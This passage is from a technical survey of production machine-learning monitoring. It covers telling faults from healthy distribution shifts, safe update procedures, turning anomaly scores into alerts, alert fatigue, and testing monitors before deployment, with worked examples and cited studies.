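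An operator can avoid the mismatch by recording the settings with every reference set and collecting new scores when the settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test open-ended answers, so the effect on a chat assistant's scores may differ in size.

### Detectors that watch different features

Several detectors running side by side can narrow down the cause. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. They ran one test martingale on the pictures and another on the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A worn camera makes the pictures grainier but should not change the distribution of distances and angles at first. A new airport changes both the pictures and the distances and angles, because its runway has a different width.

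Each martingale is a running bet that a small neural network can tell which of two samples is more recent. The network can do this better than chance only if something has changed. A correct guess multiplies the martingale's wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses.

After most shifts, both detectors eventually raised an alarm, so the diagnosis depended on which alarm came first. When the camera deteriorated, the picture detector took 15.5 steps on average and the position detector 26.2. At the new airport, the position detector took 16.4 steps and the picture detector 22.7. In both cases, the first alarm always identified the right cause. For a change in brightness, which had its own detector, the first alarm was right 89 per cent of the time.

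Hindy and colleagues also measured how much the diagnosis matters. The table shows the mean squared error of the model's position estimates, which was 0.17 before the shift.

| Shift | No action | Retraining on all data equally | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right repair was a new camera in the first case and retraining that favoured recent data in the second. Replacing the camera at the new airport was hardly better than doing nothing.

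The designers knew which shifts to expect and built a detector for each. If a shift had some other cause, one of the detectors would still react first, and the operator would get a wrong diagnosis. WATCH, which also diagnoses shifts by comparing two monitors, has a similar weakness when a shift fits none of its categories.

### A new product or a failing bearing

In a steel mill, a failing machine and a new product can both produce a lasting change in the sensor readings. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) call the new product a healthy domain shift, a lasting change that belongs to normal operation. They use "failure" for a lasting problem with a part such as a bearing, and "anomaly" for a brief deviation in the thickness of the steel.

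The data came from a simulator based on measurements from a real mill with four pairs of rollers, called stands. The first 8,000 samples were from the mill's main product. Four periods of 500 samples followed: a second product, the same product with a failing bearing on the second stand, and then two more products. Four common anomaly detectors trained on the main product tended to flag both the new products and the failure as anomalous.

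Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues detected the changes with a modified Page–Hinkley test. It tracks an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference data and the new data, rather than the average of one score, and computes this estimate from distances between neighbouring samples. New samples join the reference until the test raises an alarm, and then the reference starts again from the new data. The detector located the four changes 10 to 50 samples late, with the longest delay for the failure.

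The detector does not distinguish a failure from a new product, so after each alarm the system adapts an anomaly classifier to the new data in batches of 50. It explains the classifier's predictions to the operator with SHAP values, which show how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. An expert had named electric current and torque as the best signs of bearing wear. When the classifier adapted to the failure, the median SHAP values for current and torque on the second stand fell clearly below those for the healthy products.

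The operator then has to compare this change with the raw signals and the repair history. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues tried to automate the step by running a Page–Hinkley test on the SHAP values. The test found the changes on the second stand but also reported changes in torque on the third and fourth, which were probably false alarms.

An expert from the factory agreed with the results, but the experiment did not measure whether the explanations help operators make better decisions. It included only one failure, which began abruptly, and gradual changes remain difficult for the method. The adapted classifier also trains on labelled samples. Counting those labels would have been enough to find the failure, because 77 per cent of samples were labelled as anomalies in the failure period and only 6 to 13 per cent in the healthy periods.

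### How teams look for the cause

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked practitioners how they investigate such changes. In seven focus groups of about an hour each, 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce described real incidents and how they had traced them. The researchers then sorted the information participants had used by the part of the system it came from.

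In five of the seven sessions, participants had trouble telling technical failures from benign shifts. Missing, corrupted or outdated data was the most common fault and came up in six sessions. To reduce false alarms, one team treated a shift as important only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions.

Teams also compared subgroups to narrow down the cause. A public holiday might change sales in only one country, whereas a fault in a shared system is likely to affect many groups. One team found that its predictions had shifted in every subgroup, though not in the same way, and traced the problem to an outage in a system that supplied its data.

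Only two teams had diagrams of how data flowed from the source tables to the model. One used its diagram to find the filter that had reduced its sample size. A team without a diagram spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in data collection. Software records usually showed what had changed and when, but no team automatically compared them with the times of unusual readings.

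To learn about changes outside the system, teams asked business analysts, who might know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem. The diagnosis therefore depends on whom the team can reach and what those people remember. Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts without checking them against dashboards or incident records, so the findings are better evidence of common difficulties than of how often teams get the cause wrong.

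### Estimating what a repair would gain

When several things break at once, the operator also has to decide what to repair first. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Subscribers who really listen less are more likely to leave. But recorded listening also falls when the join that matches subscribers with their listening records fails and fills in zeros, and those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

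Assuming the wrong cause leads to a poor estimate of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues compared reweighting, which assumes that the population has changed, with optimal transport, which here assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. When behaviour changed, the average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.01 for reweighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When the data join failed, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. When both happened, they were 0.11 and 0.36, and assuming no change gave a smaller error of 0.06.

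Their own method reproduces both changes on old data with known labels. Suppose the tester finds from the logs that the join failed for 40 per cent of current subscribers. The tester removes the joined features from a random 40 per cent of the old records and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. The tester then weights the old records so that features the fault did not touch, such as country, match the current mix of subscribers. Finally, the tester runs the model on these altered records and compares its predictions with the known labels to estimate its current performance.

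To estimate what repairing one fault would gain, the tester repeats the calculation without that fault:

gain = performance without the fault − performance with all current faults.

Both terms use the current population, because the same fault may do more damage among some subscribers than others.

The tests covered 12 benchmark tasks and three time-ordered data sets, all with simulated faults. When data were missing in the benchmark tasks, the method's estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave better estimates of the F1 score.

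In a 12-week example from the music service, the largest fault was not always the one most worth repairing. In week 6, the join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, and correcting how the pipeline classified payments would have helped more. In week 12, refreshing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

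These tests estimate the effect of a fault that the operator has already found. In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues assumed that the operator had identified every introduced fault correctly and had the logs needed to reproduce it. With four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate when the operator had not identified all of the faults.

### How a fault becomes normal

Some monitors adapt automatically without diagnosing the cause. *METER* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an anomaly detector built around an autoencoder trained on past data. When a second component classifies an input as part of a new pattern, a third adjusts the autoencoder's parameters for that input. The system also updates itself when a sliding window of recent inputs contains enough unfamiliar patterns. This allows fast adaptation without labels, but the procedure does not distinguish a healthy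 new pattern from a fault.

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that such a system can adapt smoothly to a failure. Suppose the invented stream's reference set is always the latest 100,000 inputs, and a damaged lens starts blurring every picture. Half the reference pictures are blurred after one day, and all of them after two. The flag rate then returns to normal, much as a martingale's evidence fades under test-time contamination, although the model may still be making many more errors than before.

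Retraining can also teach the model a temporary pattern. One team told Leest and colleagues that short-lived events had often affected its training data. The retrained model adapted to these events, and its performance fell when the patterns disappeared.

If the baseline updates automatically, an attacker can shift it gradually. Suppose a bank compares each payment with the account's average in the previous week and flags any that is more than 20 per cent higher. A thief who controls the account and raises the payments by 15 per cent a week never triggers a flag. The payments double in five weeks and exceed ten times their original size after 17. If the bank had kept a fixed baseline from before the theft, it would have flagged the payments in the second week.

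An attacker needs more inputs to move a baseline that many senders share. Suppose a monitor recalculates the mean and standard deviation of all scores every day and flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean. An attacker sends a share q of the inputs, all scoring just below the limit. If the normal inputs do not change and q is below 0.1, repeated updates raise the limit from 3 to

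3 / √(1 − 10q)

normal standard deviations above the normal mean. With 1 per cent of the stream, the attacker can raise the limit only to about 3.2, and with 5 per cent to about 4.2. With 10 per cent or more, the limit keeps rising, because each day's inputs make room for stranger ones the next day.

In the invented stream, a 5 per cent share is 2,500 inputs a day, and a plot of the scores should show them bunched just below the limit. Using the median and the middle half of the scores, as Fisch and colleagues do for their baseline, also reduces the influence of a small group of attackers. This does not protect the single bank account, where the thief supplies all the data.

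### Fixed references, windows and retraining

Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, distinguish blind retraining, which follows a schedule, from informed retraining, which happens only when a detector reports a change. They treat the choice of training data as a separate decision. A model can train on all past data, which may include patterns that no longer occur, or on a sliding window of recent data, which may leave out rare but normal inputs.

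| Policy | After a healthy shift | After an undiagnosed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Keeps treating the new normal as strange | Keeps showing the fault |
| Sliding window | Adapts as the window fills | Learns the fault as the window fills |
| Retraining on schedule | Stays outdated until the next date | Learns the fault on the next date |
| Retraining on every alarm | Adapts soon after detection | Learns the fault soon after detection |

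Hindy and colleagues compared repairs on alarm with scheduled maintenance in their aircraft simulation, where shifts occurred at random, once every 100 steps on average. Repairs on alarm gave a mean squared error of 0.259 and no crashes. Maintenance every 100 steps, which included every type of repair, gave an error of 0.301 and an average of 5.6 crashes. In another test, maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower error than repairs on alarm (0.248 compared with 0.281) but still averaged 3.8 crashes. A shift soon after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 steps, before the next maintenance.

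*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a deployed model can perform well with fewer updates. A small device classified images as normal or anomalous while a server trained newer versions of the model. The device received a new version after every batch, after a shift alarm, at random times or never. In one test with 755 batches and 54 shifts, the shift detector caught 39 shifts and raised 35 false alarms, so the device received 74 updates. Its F1 score was close to that of a device updated after every batch. The same number of updates at random times gave worse results, and no updates gave the worst.

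False alarms triggered almost half of the alarm-based updates, but these updates did little harm because the server had accurate labels for its training data. Without labels, an operator would risk training the model on a fault with each unnecessary update. The server also kept training between alarms, so the experiment shows when to send a new model to a device rather than when to start retraining.

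Continuously updating the baseline can work well when most lasting changes are healthy, as with Wette and Heinrichs's weather forecaster. If a fault or an attack is realistically possible, it is safer to investigate alarms and update only after finding the cause.

### A safe order for an update

None of these experiments tested a full update procedure, but their results and the calculations above suggest the following order.

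1. Quarantine the flagged inputs and all other data since the estimated start of the shift. Keep them out of the training and reference sets, but do not delete them. If a monitor flags the highest 1 per cent of scores and permanently drops them from each new reference set, the threshold falls with every update. After ten updates, the monitor would flag about 10.5 per cent of normal inputs. Reviewers therefore have to return the normal ones.

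2. Confirm the cause with the checks in the first table. If it is a fault or an attack, repair the fault or block the sender, and leave the baseline alone. If it is a passing event, wait for the stream to return to normal. While the cause is uncertain, the operator can send affected inputs to a person or use a simpler fallback system.

3. Update only what is out of date. After a benign shift, a new reference set may be enough. After a harmful one, the model may need retraining on reviewed data from the new period, together with older data for conditions that are likely to return. Test the new model on labelled data from both periods before using it.

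4. Recalibrate by scoring held-out normal inputs with the new model and the settings it will use in service. Do not mix these with scores from the old model. Collecting enough new scores may take days, or longer if people have to review the inputs first. Until then, the monitor can use a smaller set with a less strict threshold, at the cost of more false flags.

5. Restart the shift detectors. Set each CUSUM total to 0 and each martingale's wealth to 1, since the old values measure evidence against a baseline that no longer applies. A restart also renews the permitted chance of a false alarm. With a limit of 1 per cent and 12 restarts a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year can approach 12 per cent. An owner who wants a yearly limit of 1 per cent has to divide it among the restarts.

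6. Keep the old reference set, along with the old model and its settings. Scoring a daily sample of inputs with the old model can reveal slow movement that each new baseline hides. The old version also gives the operator something to return to if the new pattern disappears or the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

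## Turning scores into alerts

Finding the cause of a shift can take days, and inputs keep arriving in the meantime. When a single input is flagged, the system can hold it, send it to a reviewer or pass it to a simpler fallback model. An alarm applies to the whole stream, and staff can respond by investigating, restricting the model to conditions it still handles well, or rolling back to an earlier version.

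Mixing flags and alarms causes problems. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, the hypothetical monitor raises about 540 flags a day, and an engineer who received a message for each one would soon stop reading them. An alarm in the reviewers' queue would look like another case.

The two routes still have to be connected, because after a complete shift the monitor may flag every input. The alarm should then suspend individual review and apply one rule to the whole stream, such as using the fallback model until staff find the cause.

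### When a flag is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that an input is anomalous, A the cost of acting on a normal input, and M the loss that acting prevents when the input is anomalous. Acting saves pM on average and wastes (1 − p)A. It is therefore worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + M).

Suppose the invented inputs are card payments. A review costs €5, a missed fraud costs €625, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of frauds. Reviewing a fraudulent payment saves 0.8 × 625 − 5 = €495 on average, so the bank should review any payment whose probability of fraud is above 5/(5 + 495), or 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, a review on average saves €14.85 and wastes €4.85. At 0.5 per cent, it wastes about twice as much as it saves.

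Reviewing flags can therefore be worthwhile even when most of them are wrong. If 40 of the 540 daily flags are right, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, reviewing those 40 saves €19,800 a day, while reviewing the 500 false flags costs €2,500.

A stronger action requires a higher probability of fraud. Suppose that blocking a payment prevents the whole €625 loss but costs €100 in lost business when the payment is genuine. Blocking is then better than doing nothing above about 14 per cent, but reviewing is better than blocking up to about 42 per cent. The bank should therefore let payments through below 1 per cent, review them between 1 and 42 per cent, and block them above that.

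### Why the rule needs a calibrated probability

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 3 per cent of the inputs given a probability of 3 per cent are anomalous. Most anomaly scores are not probabilities. If the bank put a raw score between 0 and 1 into the rule, it would review every payment scoring above 0.01 and block every one above 0.42, which might be most of the stream. A conformal p-value can't replace p either, because it doesn't account for how common anomalies are.

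The owner can calibrate a score by having people check random samples from each score range and count the anomalies. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Inputs checked | Anomalies found | Estimated probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | Let through |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | Review |
| Above 0.97 | 200 | 100 | 50% | Block |

These probabilities hold only while anomalies stay about as common as they were during the check. If a burst makes similar anomalies ten times as common, the probability for scores between 0.80 and 0.90 rises from 0.6 per cent to about 6 per cent, and those payments become worth reviewing too. An alarm can therefore be a reason to change the threshold for flags.

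### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm can also lead to actions with different downsides. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) give each response its own conditions. Their system retrains the model only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70 per cent of the labels for the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has flagged a change but one of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

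A retrained model first receives 20 per cent of the inputs, then all of them, while the old model stays ready. The system rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or if the inputs fail a corruption check several times in a row. After a rollback for corruption, the system waits to retrain until 200 consecutive inputs have passed the check or a time limit has expired.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared this system with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, five of them partly synthetic. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for each action. The penalty was 5 per cent of the retraining penalty for an alert and 20 per cent for a rollback. When the retraining penalty equalled one wrong prediction or less, retraining on schedule or at every detected change did best or tied for best on every stream. When it equalled 100 wrong predictions, the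 system beat retraining at every detected change on five streams and scheduled retraining on six.

The extra checks were therefore worthwhile mainly when retraining was expensive, and even then only on some streams. The scoring weighted all errors equally, so the result could differ where a bad model can do serious damage. Labels also arrived after only 800 inputs, which would be 23 minutes in the invented stream.

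### From run length to working days

Statistical settings are expressed in numbers of inputs, but staff need to know how often false alarms will interrupt them. At 50,000 inputs a day, an average run length of 20,000 means a false alarm about every ten hours on average. Reducing that to an average of one every 90 days requires an average run length of 4.5 million. Even then, if false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a given 90 days is about 63 per cent.

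Parallel monitors multiply the number of false alarms. The table assumes that each monitor restarts after an alarm.

| Monitors | Inputs per monitor per day | Average run length of each | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 9.6 hours |
| 1 | 50,000 | 4.5 million | 90 days |
| 100, one per feature | 50,000 | 4.5 million | 21.6 hours |
| 100, one per feature | 50,000 | 450 million | 90 days |
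| 20, one per camera | 2,500 | 4.5 million | 90 days |

Together, the 20 camera monitors cause no more false alarms than a single monitor would, because each tests only part of the inputs. The 100 feature monitors each test the whole stream, so their false alarms add up. This is true even if the features are related, although the false alarms may then come in clusters. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) calls the expected number of false detections across all monitors the per-family error rate.

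Delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so a longer run length adds little delay unless the shift is weak. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) simulates a shift of half a standard deviation. For a shift of that size, raising the run length from 4.5 million to 450 million adds about 37 inputs of delay, or one minute of the invented stream. For the much weaker shift in which daily anomalies double from 50 to 100, the same increase adds nearly six hours.

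Some popular detectors have no stated false-alarm rate, so their settings can't be converted this way. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of a feature's values in each bin with the share in the reference data. Many teams raise an alarm above 0.2, whatever the batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this threshold with ten bins on census data with 14 features. Each test drew a new batch on each of 30 simulated days, with no real change in the data. Over five repetitions, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200.

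Chance explains most of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50. Singh's results for other detectors are harder to use. A daily test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the three statistical tests averaged 0.6 or fewer. Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold for multiple tests greatly reduces false alarms, yet the reported counts are the same with and without it.

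### Severity and persistence

Some alarms need an answer within minutes, while others can wait until the next working day. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, bases this choice on an error budget, the number of failures a service is allowed in a given period. It recommends an urgent message, called a page, when a service uses 2 per cent of its 30-day budget in an hour or 5 per cent in six hours. If the service uses 10 per cent in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough.

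The same scheme can be adapted to a model. The hypothetical classifier normally misclassifies 4 per cent of inputs, and its owner tolerates 5 per cent. The difference allows 15,000 extra errors in 30 days.

| Extra errors | Period | Error rate during the period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 hour | 18.4% | Page |
| 750 | 6 hours | 10% | Page |
| 1,500 | 3 days | 5% | Ticket |

Late labels limit this approach. If reviewers label a random 500 inputs a day, they produce an average of 21 labels an hour. At an error rate of 18.4 per cent, about four of those would be errors, but a normal hour would also have four or more by chance once every four or five days. A page within the hour would therefore have to rely on a shift detector or failed data checks, and labels would confirm the harm later.

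To avoid alerts about brief disturbances, many teams require a problem to persist for a set time before an alert is sent. Google advises against this for error rates, because it delays alerts about total outages as long as alerts about mild problems. In its example of a service that is allowed to fail 0.1 per cent of the time, a one-hour outage uses 140 per cent of the monthly error budget before a one-hour rule triggers an alert. Such rules can also miss repeated short failures. If the service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, a ten-minute rule never triggers an alert, although each failure uses almost 12 per cent of the budget.

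Google adds up errors over a long window and over another one-twelfth as long, and sends an alert only when both are above the limit. The long window catches repeated bursts, and the short one ends the alert soon after the problem stops. The system should also suppress duplicate alerts, since one severe failure can cross the limits for the one-hour, six-hour and three-day windows at the same time.

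### Grouping flags and limiting the queue

Related flags should reach staff as one case. If 16 flags in half an hour come from one camera, a single message with the camera's name and a few pictures is more useful than 16 separate ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a similar practice called risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds to a running score for the user or machine, and analysts receive an alert only when that score crosses a threshold. An attacker could evade this by spreading inputs over many accounts, so the monitor should also group flags whose inputs have similar features.

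Grouping may still leave more cases than people can review. If the invented monitor raises 540 flags a day and reviewers can handle 200, the queue grows by 340 a day. After a month it holds about 10,200 flags, and a new fraud at the back of the queue will wait about 51 days for review.

When capacity is short, reviewing one input means leaving another unreviewed, so a needless review costs more than €5. The bank should rank flags by expected savings and review the top 200. It also needs a default decision for the rest, because a payment held indefinitely is in effect blocked. The survey of security operations reports that analysts' fatigue peaks when shifts change, and it describes systems that account for workload and shift times when assigning alerts.

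### Acting before a person can respond

If an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to a page, about 520 more inputs arrive in the invented stream. Staff may be able to correct the decisions on those inputs later if they concern marked images, but not if money has already left an account. Google gives the more extreme example of a service that must work 99.999 per cent of the time. A total outage uses up its monthly downtime allowance in 26 seconds, before most alerts could reach anyone.

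In such cases, the system has to act first and alert someone afterwards. The automatic action should be easy to reverse and safe even when the alarm is false. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described keeping an older or simpler model ready as a fallback. One team switched to its fallback when the main model's performance dropped, provided the fallback was still performing within a set range.

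An automatic rule also has to tell a broken model from one that has adapted correctly. After a real change in the correct labels, a good new model should disagree with an outdated one on nearly every input. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore decided against rolling back a new model based on strong disagreement alone, which they had first considered. Their final rule also requires the new model to give the same answer for every input while the old model's answers still vary. The rule needs no labels, so it can act before they arrive, but it catches only this kind of failure.

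### How precise alerts are in practice

Few measurements of alert precision, the share of alerts that are right, come from machine-learning systems in production. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested alerts about corrupted data in models that recommend media to Instagram users. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluated a cyberattack detector. For ordinary software monitoring, *Lumos* (2020) provides figures for alerts on web application performance metrics, and *AlertGuardian* (2026) provides them for alerts on a company's cloud systems.

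| Source | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | Two pipelines, about a month of daily data each, at least 20,000 features | Precision 2.9 and 1.3 times that of an earlier method, with 90% of failures caught |
| *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* | 1,088 alerts graded by customers in 208 organisations | 80.1% precision |
| *Lumos* | Metrics from two teams, hundreds of alerts a month | Over 90% of alerts unnecessary |
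| *AlertGuardian* | One company's system with more than 10,000 alert rules | Daily alerts cut from 300,000 to about 15,000 |

Shankar and colleagues reduced false alerts by grouping correlated features and raising an alert only when a day's group averages differed strongly from those of earlier days. Their test was small. Under the strictest definition of failure, only about five days in one pipeline (17 per cent) were failures. In the other, between 44 and 59 per cent of days were failures, so alerting every day would have given a precision in that range. They calculated precision at the threshold that caught 90 per cent of failures in the same data, so an engineer choosing a threshold in advance might do worse. They report that the method reduced alert fatigue, but do not say how many alerts were ignored or hours saved.

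The 80.1 per cent precision for security alerts was measured only on alerts that customers chose to grade, and ten organisations supplied 23 per cent of the grades. Precision was lower, at 72.9 per cent, for alerts about the first stage of an attack, when there is little context and a harmless login can look suspicious.

An alert system can also have high precision and still miss events. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that ran for a month on more than 10,000 graphics processors and predicted which would fail. Each false alert caused costly work, so the designers chose the threshold that gave the highest precision while still catching a minimum share of failures in validation data. They report the live system's precision but not the share of failures it caught, because the total number of failures is confidential.

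The *Lumos* and *AlertGuardian* figures show how large the problem can be in software monitoring, but they may not apply to model monitors. *AlertGuardian* also reports 98 per cent accuracy in deciding, for each one-minute window of remaining alerts, whether an engineer has to act. At that accuracy, a system with remaining alerts in every minute of the day would still make about 29 wrong decisions a day. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed problems from needless calls to engineers.

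### How alerts stop working

Engineers often mute alerts that are usually wrong. Shankar and colleagues report that an earlier rule at Meta notified the engineer on duty when the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30 per cent. It produced so many false alerts that engineers silenced them. Some improved the rule by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of effort, and they eventually abandoned the method.

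The interviews in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* describe the same pattern elsewhere. One engineer estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action. At another company, new team members dreaded being on duty because they couldn't tell which alerts mattered, so each shift included a second person who was there to learn. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), another interview study, found that false alerts led engineers to silence alerts and risk missing real drops in performance. These accounts explain how fatigue develops, but they do not measure how many real failures engineers missed because of it.

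Raising a threshold after a noisy night can do as much damage as muting the alarm. Suppose the example monitor raises an alarm when a window of 1,000 inputs contains 25 flags. A harmless burst wakes an engineer three times, so the engineer raises the threshold to 40. If a real shift later increases the flag rate from 1 to 2.5 per cent, the monitor would detect it after about a week on average, instead of about an hour with the old threshold. Grouping the flags from the burst into one case would have spared the engineer two of the three calls without this delay. Any unavoidable temporary change should have an expiry date, so that the old threshold returns unless someone decides otherwise.

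Alerts also fail when nobody is responsible for them. Engineers in both interview studies said hand-set limits on data became hard to maintain as the people who understood them left. Several teams put all their model faults into one shared queue, which was often too long to clear in time. Some organisations assign each model an engineer on duty for one or two weeks. The engineer opens a ticket for every incident and writes a report at the end of the shift. A monitor's owner can also attach to each alert the name of the team on duty, a response deadline and a second person to contact if the deadline passes.

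## Testing the monitor before relying on it

An alerting plan depends on figures such as the number of false alarms per month and the detection delay. An owner can estimate these before the monitor goes live. Running the monitor on recorded normal traffic gives a count of false alarms. The owner can then add anomalies and shifts to copies of the recording and check whether and how quickly the monitor responds.

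### Replaying normal traffic

The recording should pass through the complete system, from raw inputs to alerts, in its original order. A Monday morning rush or a run of repeated requests can cause an alarm even if each input is ordinary. Shuffling the recording would spread these inputs out and hide the problem.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffle their streams in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, because real data may contain unknown shifts that would distort a comparison between detectors. Shuffling also removes daily and seasonal patterns, so it is better suited to comparing detectors than to estimating how often false alarms will interrupt staff.

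Labels should reach the monitor with the same delay in the replay as in service. Everyday anomalies should stay in the recording, since the monitor must handle them too. A person should check every alarm, because a recording of several months may include a real shift.

An owner can reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, so a low false-alarm count means little unless the detector is also tested on streams that contain shifts. In *What Changed?* (2026), researchers looked for settings at which several detectors raised no alarms on simulated streams without shifts. Page–Hinkley raised none only at a threshold where it also missed every shift in one group of test streams. Two other detectors raised false alarms at every setting tried.

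### How many quiet days are enough

Suppose the owner of the invented classifier wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the monitor raises fewer than one false alarm in 30 days. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one in 30 days, the chance of seeing none in T days is

e^(−T/30).

This falls to 5 per cent when T is 30 × ln 20, or about 90 days. The owner therefore needs about 90 days of normal traffic, or 4.5 million inputs, without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 142 days.

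A monitor that meets the target can still fail this test. If its true rate is one false alarm in 90 days, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the replay without one. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one false alarm in 850 days.

Replaying nine days of traffic ten times still gives only nine days of evidence, because the same events recur each time. Ninety days of spring traffic are also weak evidence about December. Recording twenty cameras for the same four and a half days gives 90 camera-days, but their false alarms may not be independent because the cameras share the same weather and holidays.

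A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm needs a different test. To support a limit of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need 299 independent runs without a false alarm, each as long as the period the claim covers. Few owners have that much traffic, so most have to rely on simulated streams and the mathematical proof of the limit. Simulations can reveal programming errors, but they cannot show that real traffic meets the proof's assumptions.

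### Injecting anomalies and shifts

Recorded traffic rarely contains enough known anomalies to test detection. Olteanu and colleagues point out that experts have to label very large data sets to find enough of them. In the invented stream, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 randomly chosen inputs to find 100 anomalies. Injecting anomalies takes less work, and the tester knows exactly when each one begins.

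The table lists the right response to each kind of test.

| Test | Right response | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | Neither flag nor alarm | False flags and false alarms |
| Single anomaly | Flag | Missed anomaly, or an alarm |
| Burst | Flags, grouped as one case | An alarm for a sustained shift |
| Benign shift | Alarm from the shift detector only | An alarm from the loss monitor |
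| Harmful shift, inputs ordinary one by one | Alarm | Missed or late alarm |
| Harmful shift, inputs clearly strange | Both flags and alarm | Missed or late alarm, or an unmanageable queue of flags |
| Concept shift, inputs unchanged | Alarm from the loss monitor once labels arrive | Missed or late alarm |

Before the test, the owner has to decide whether an alarm about a benign shift counts as correct. Cerqueira and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels as a shift to detect. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) hold that only a fall in the model's performance calls for action. An alarm about a harmless change in lighting would be correct under the first rule and false under the second.

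The tester should introduce each shift both abruptly and gradually. For a gradual shift, the tester can replace a growing share of the normal inputs with shifted ones, going from none to all over a week. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 data sets and found that the detectors generally did worse on gradual changes. The tester should also start some shifts within an hour of the monitor's launch and others after two months of normal traffic, because a long normal period can make betting detectors slower to respond.

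Detecting a single test shift is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of shifts of a given kind, the owner needs 29 detections in 29 independent trials. The trials should vary the time of day, the source and the strength of the shift.

### Counting flags, alarms and delays

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of anomalies that the monitor catches. In the earlier example, where 40 of the 540 daily flags are right, precision is 7.4 per cent and recall is 80 per cent.

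To score alarms, the tester first has to set a deadline for detecting a shift. Iovine and colleagues call the first alarm within the permitted time a true detection, further alarms in that time repeated alarms, and any alarm outside it a false alarm. A shift with no alarm before the deadline counts as missed. Without a category for repeated alarms, a detector that raises five alarms for one shift could be scored as making five detections, or one detection and four false alarms.

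When a shift is gradual, whether an alarm counts as correct can depend on when the deadline starts. Suppose a shift takes 20,000 inputs to complete, the permitted delay is 5,000 inputs, and the alarm comes 12,000 inputs after the shift begins. Iovine and colleagues measure the delay from the beginning of the shift, so they would count a missed shift and a false alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues would count the same alarm as correct, because they would accept any alarm from the beginning of the shift until 5,000 inputs after it is complete.

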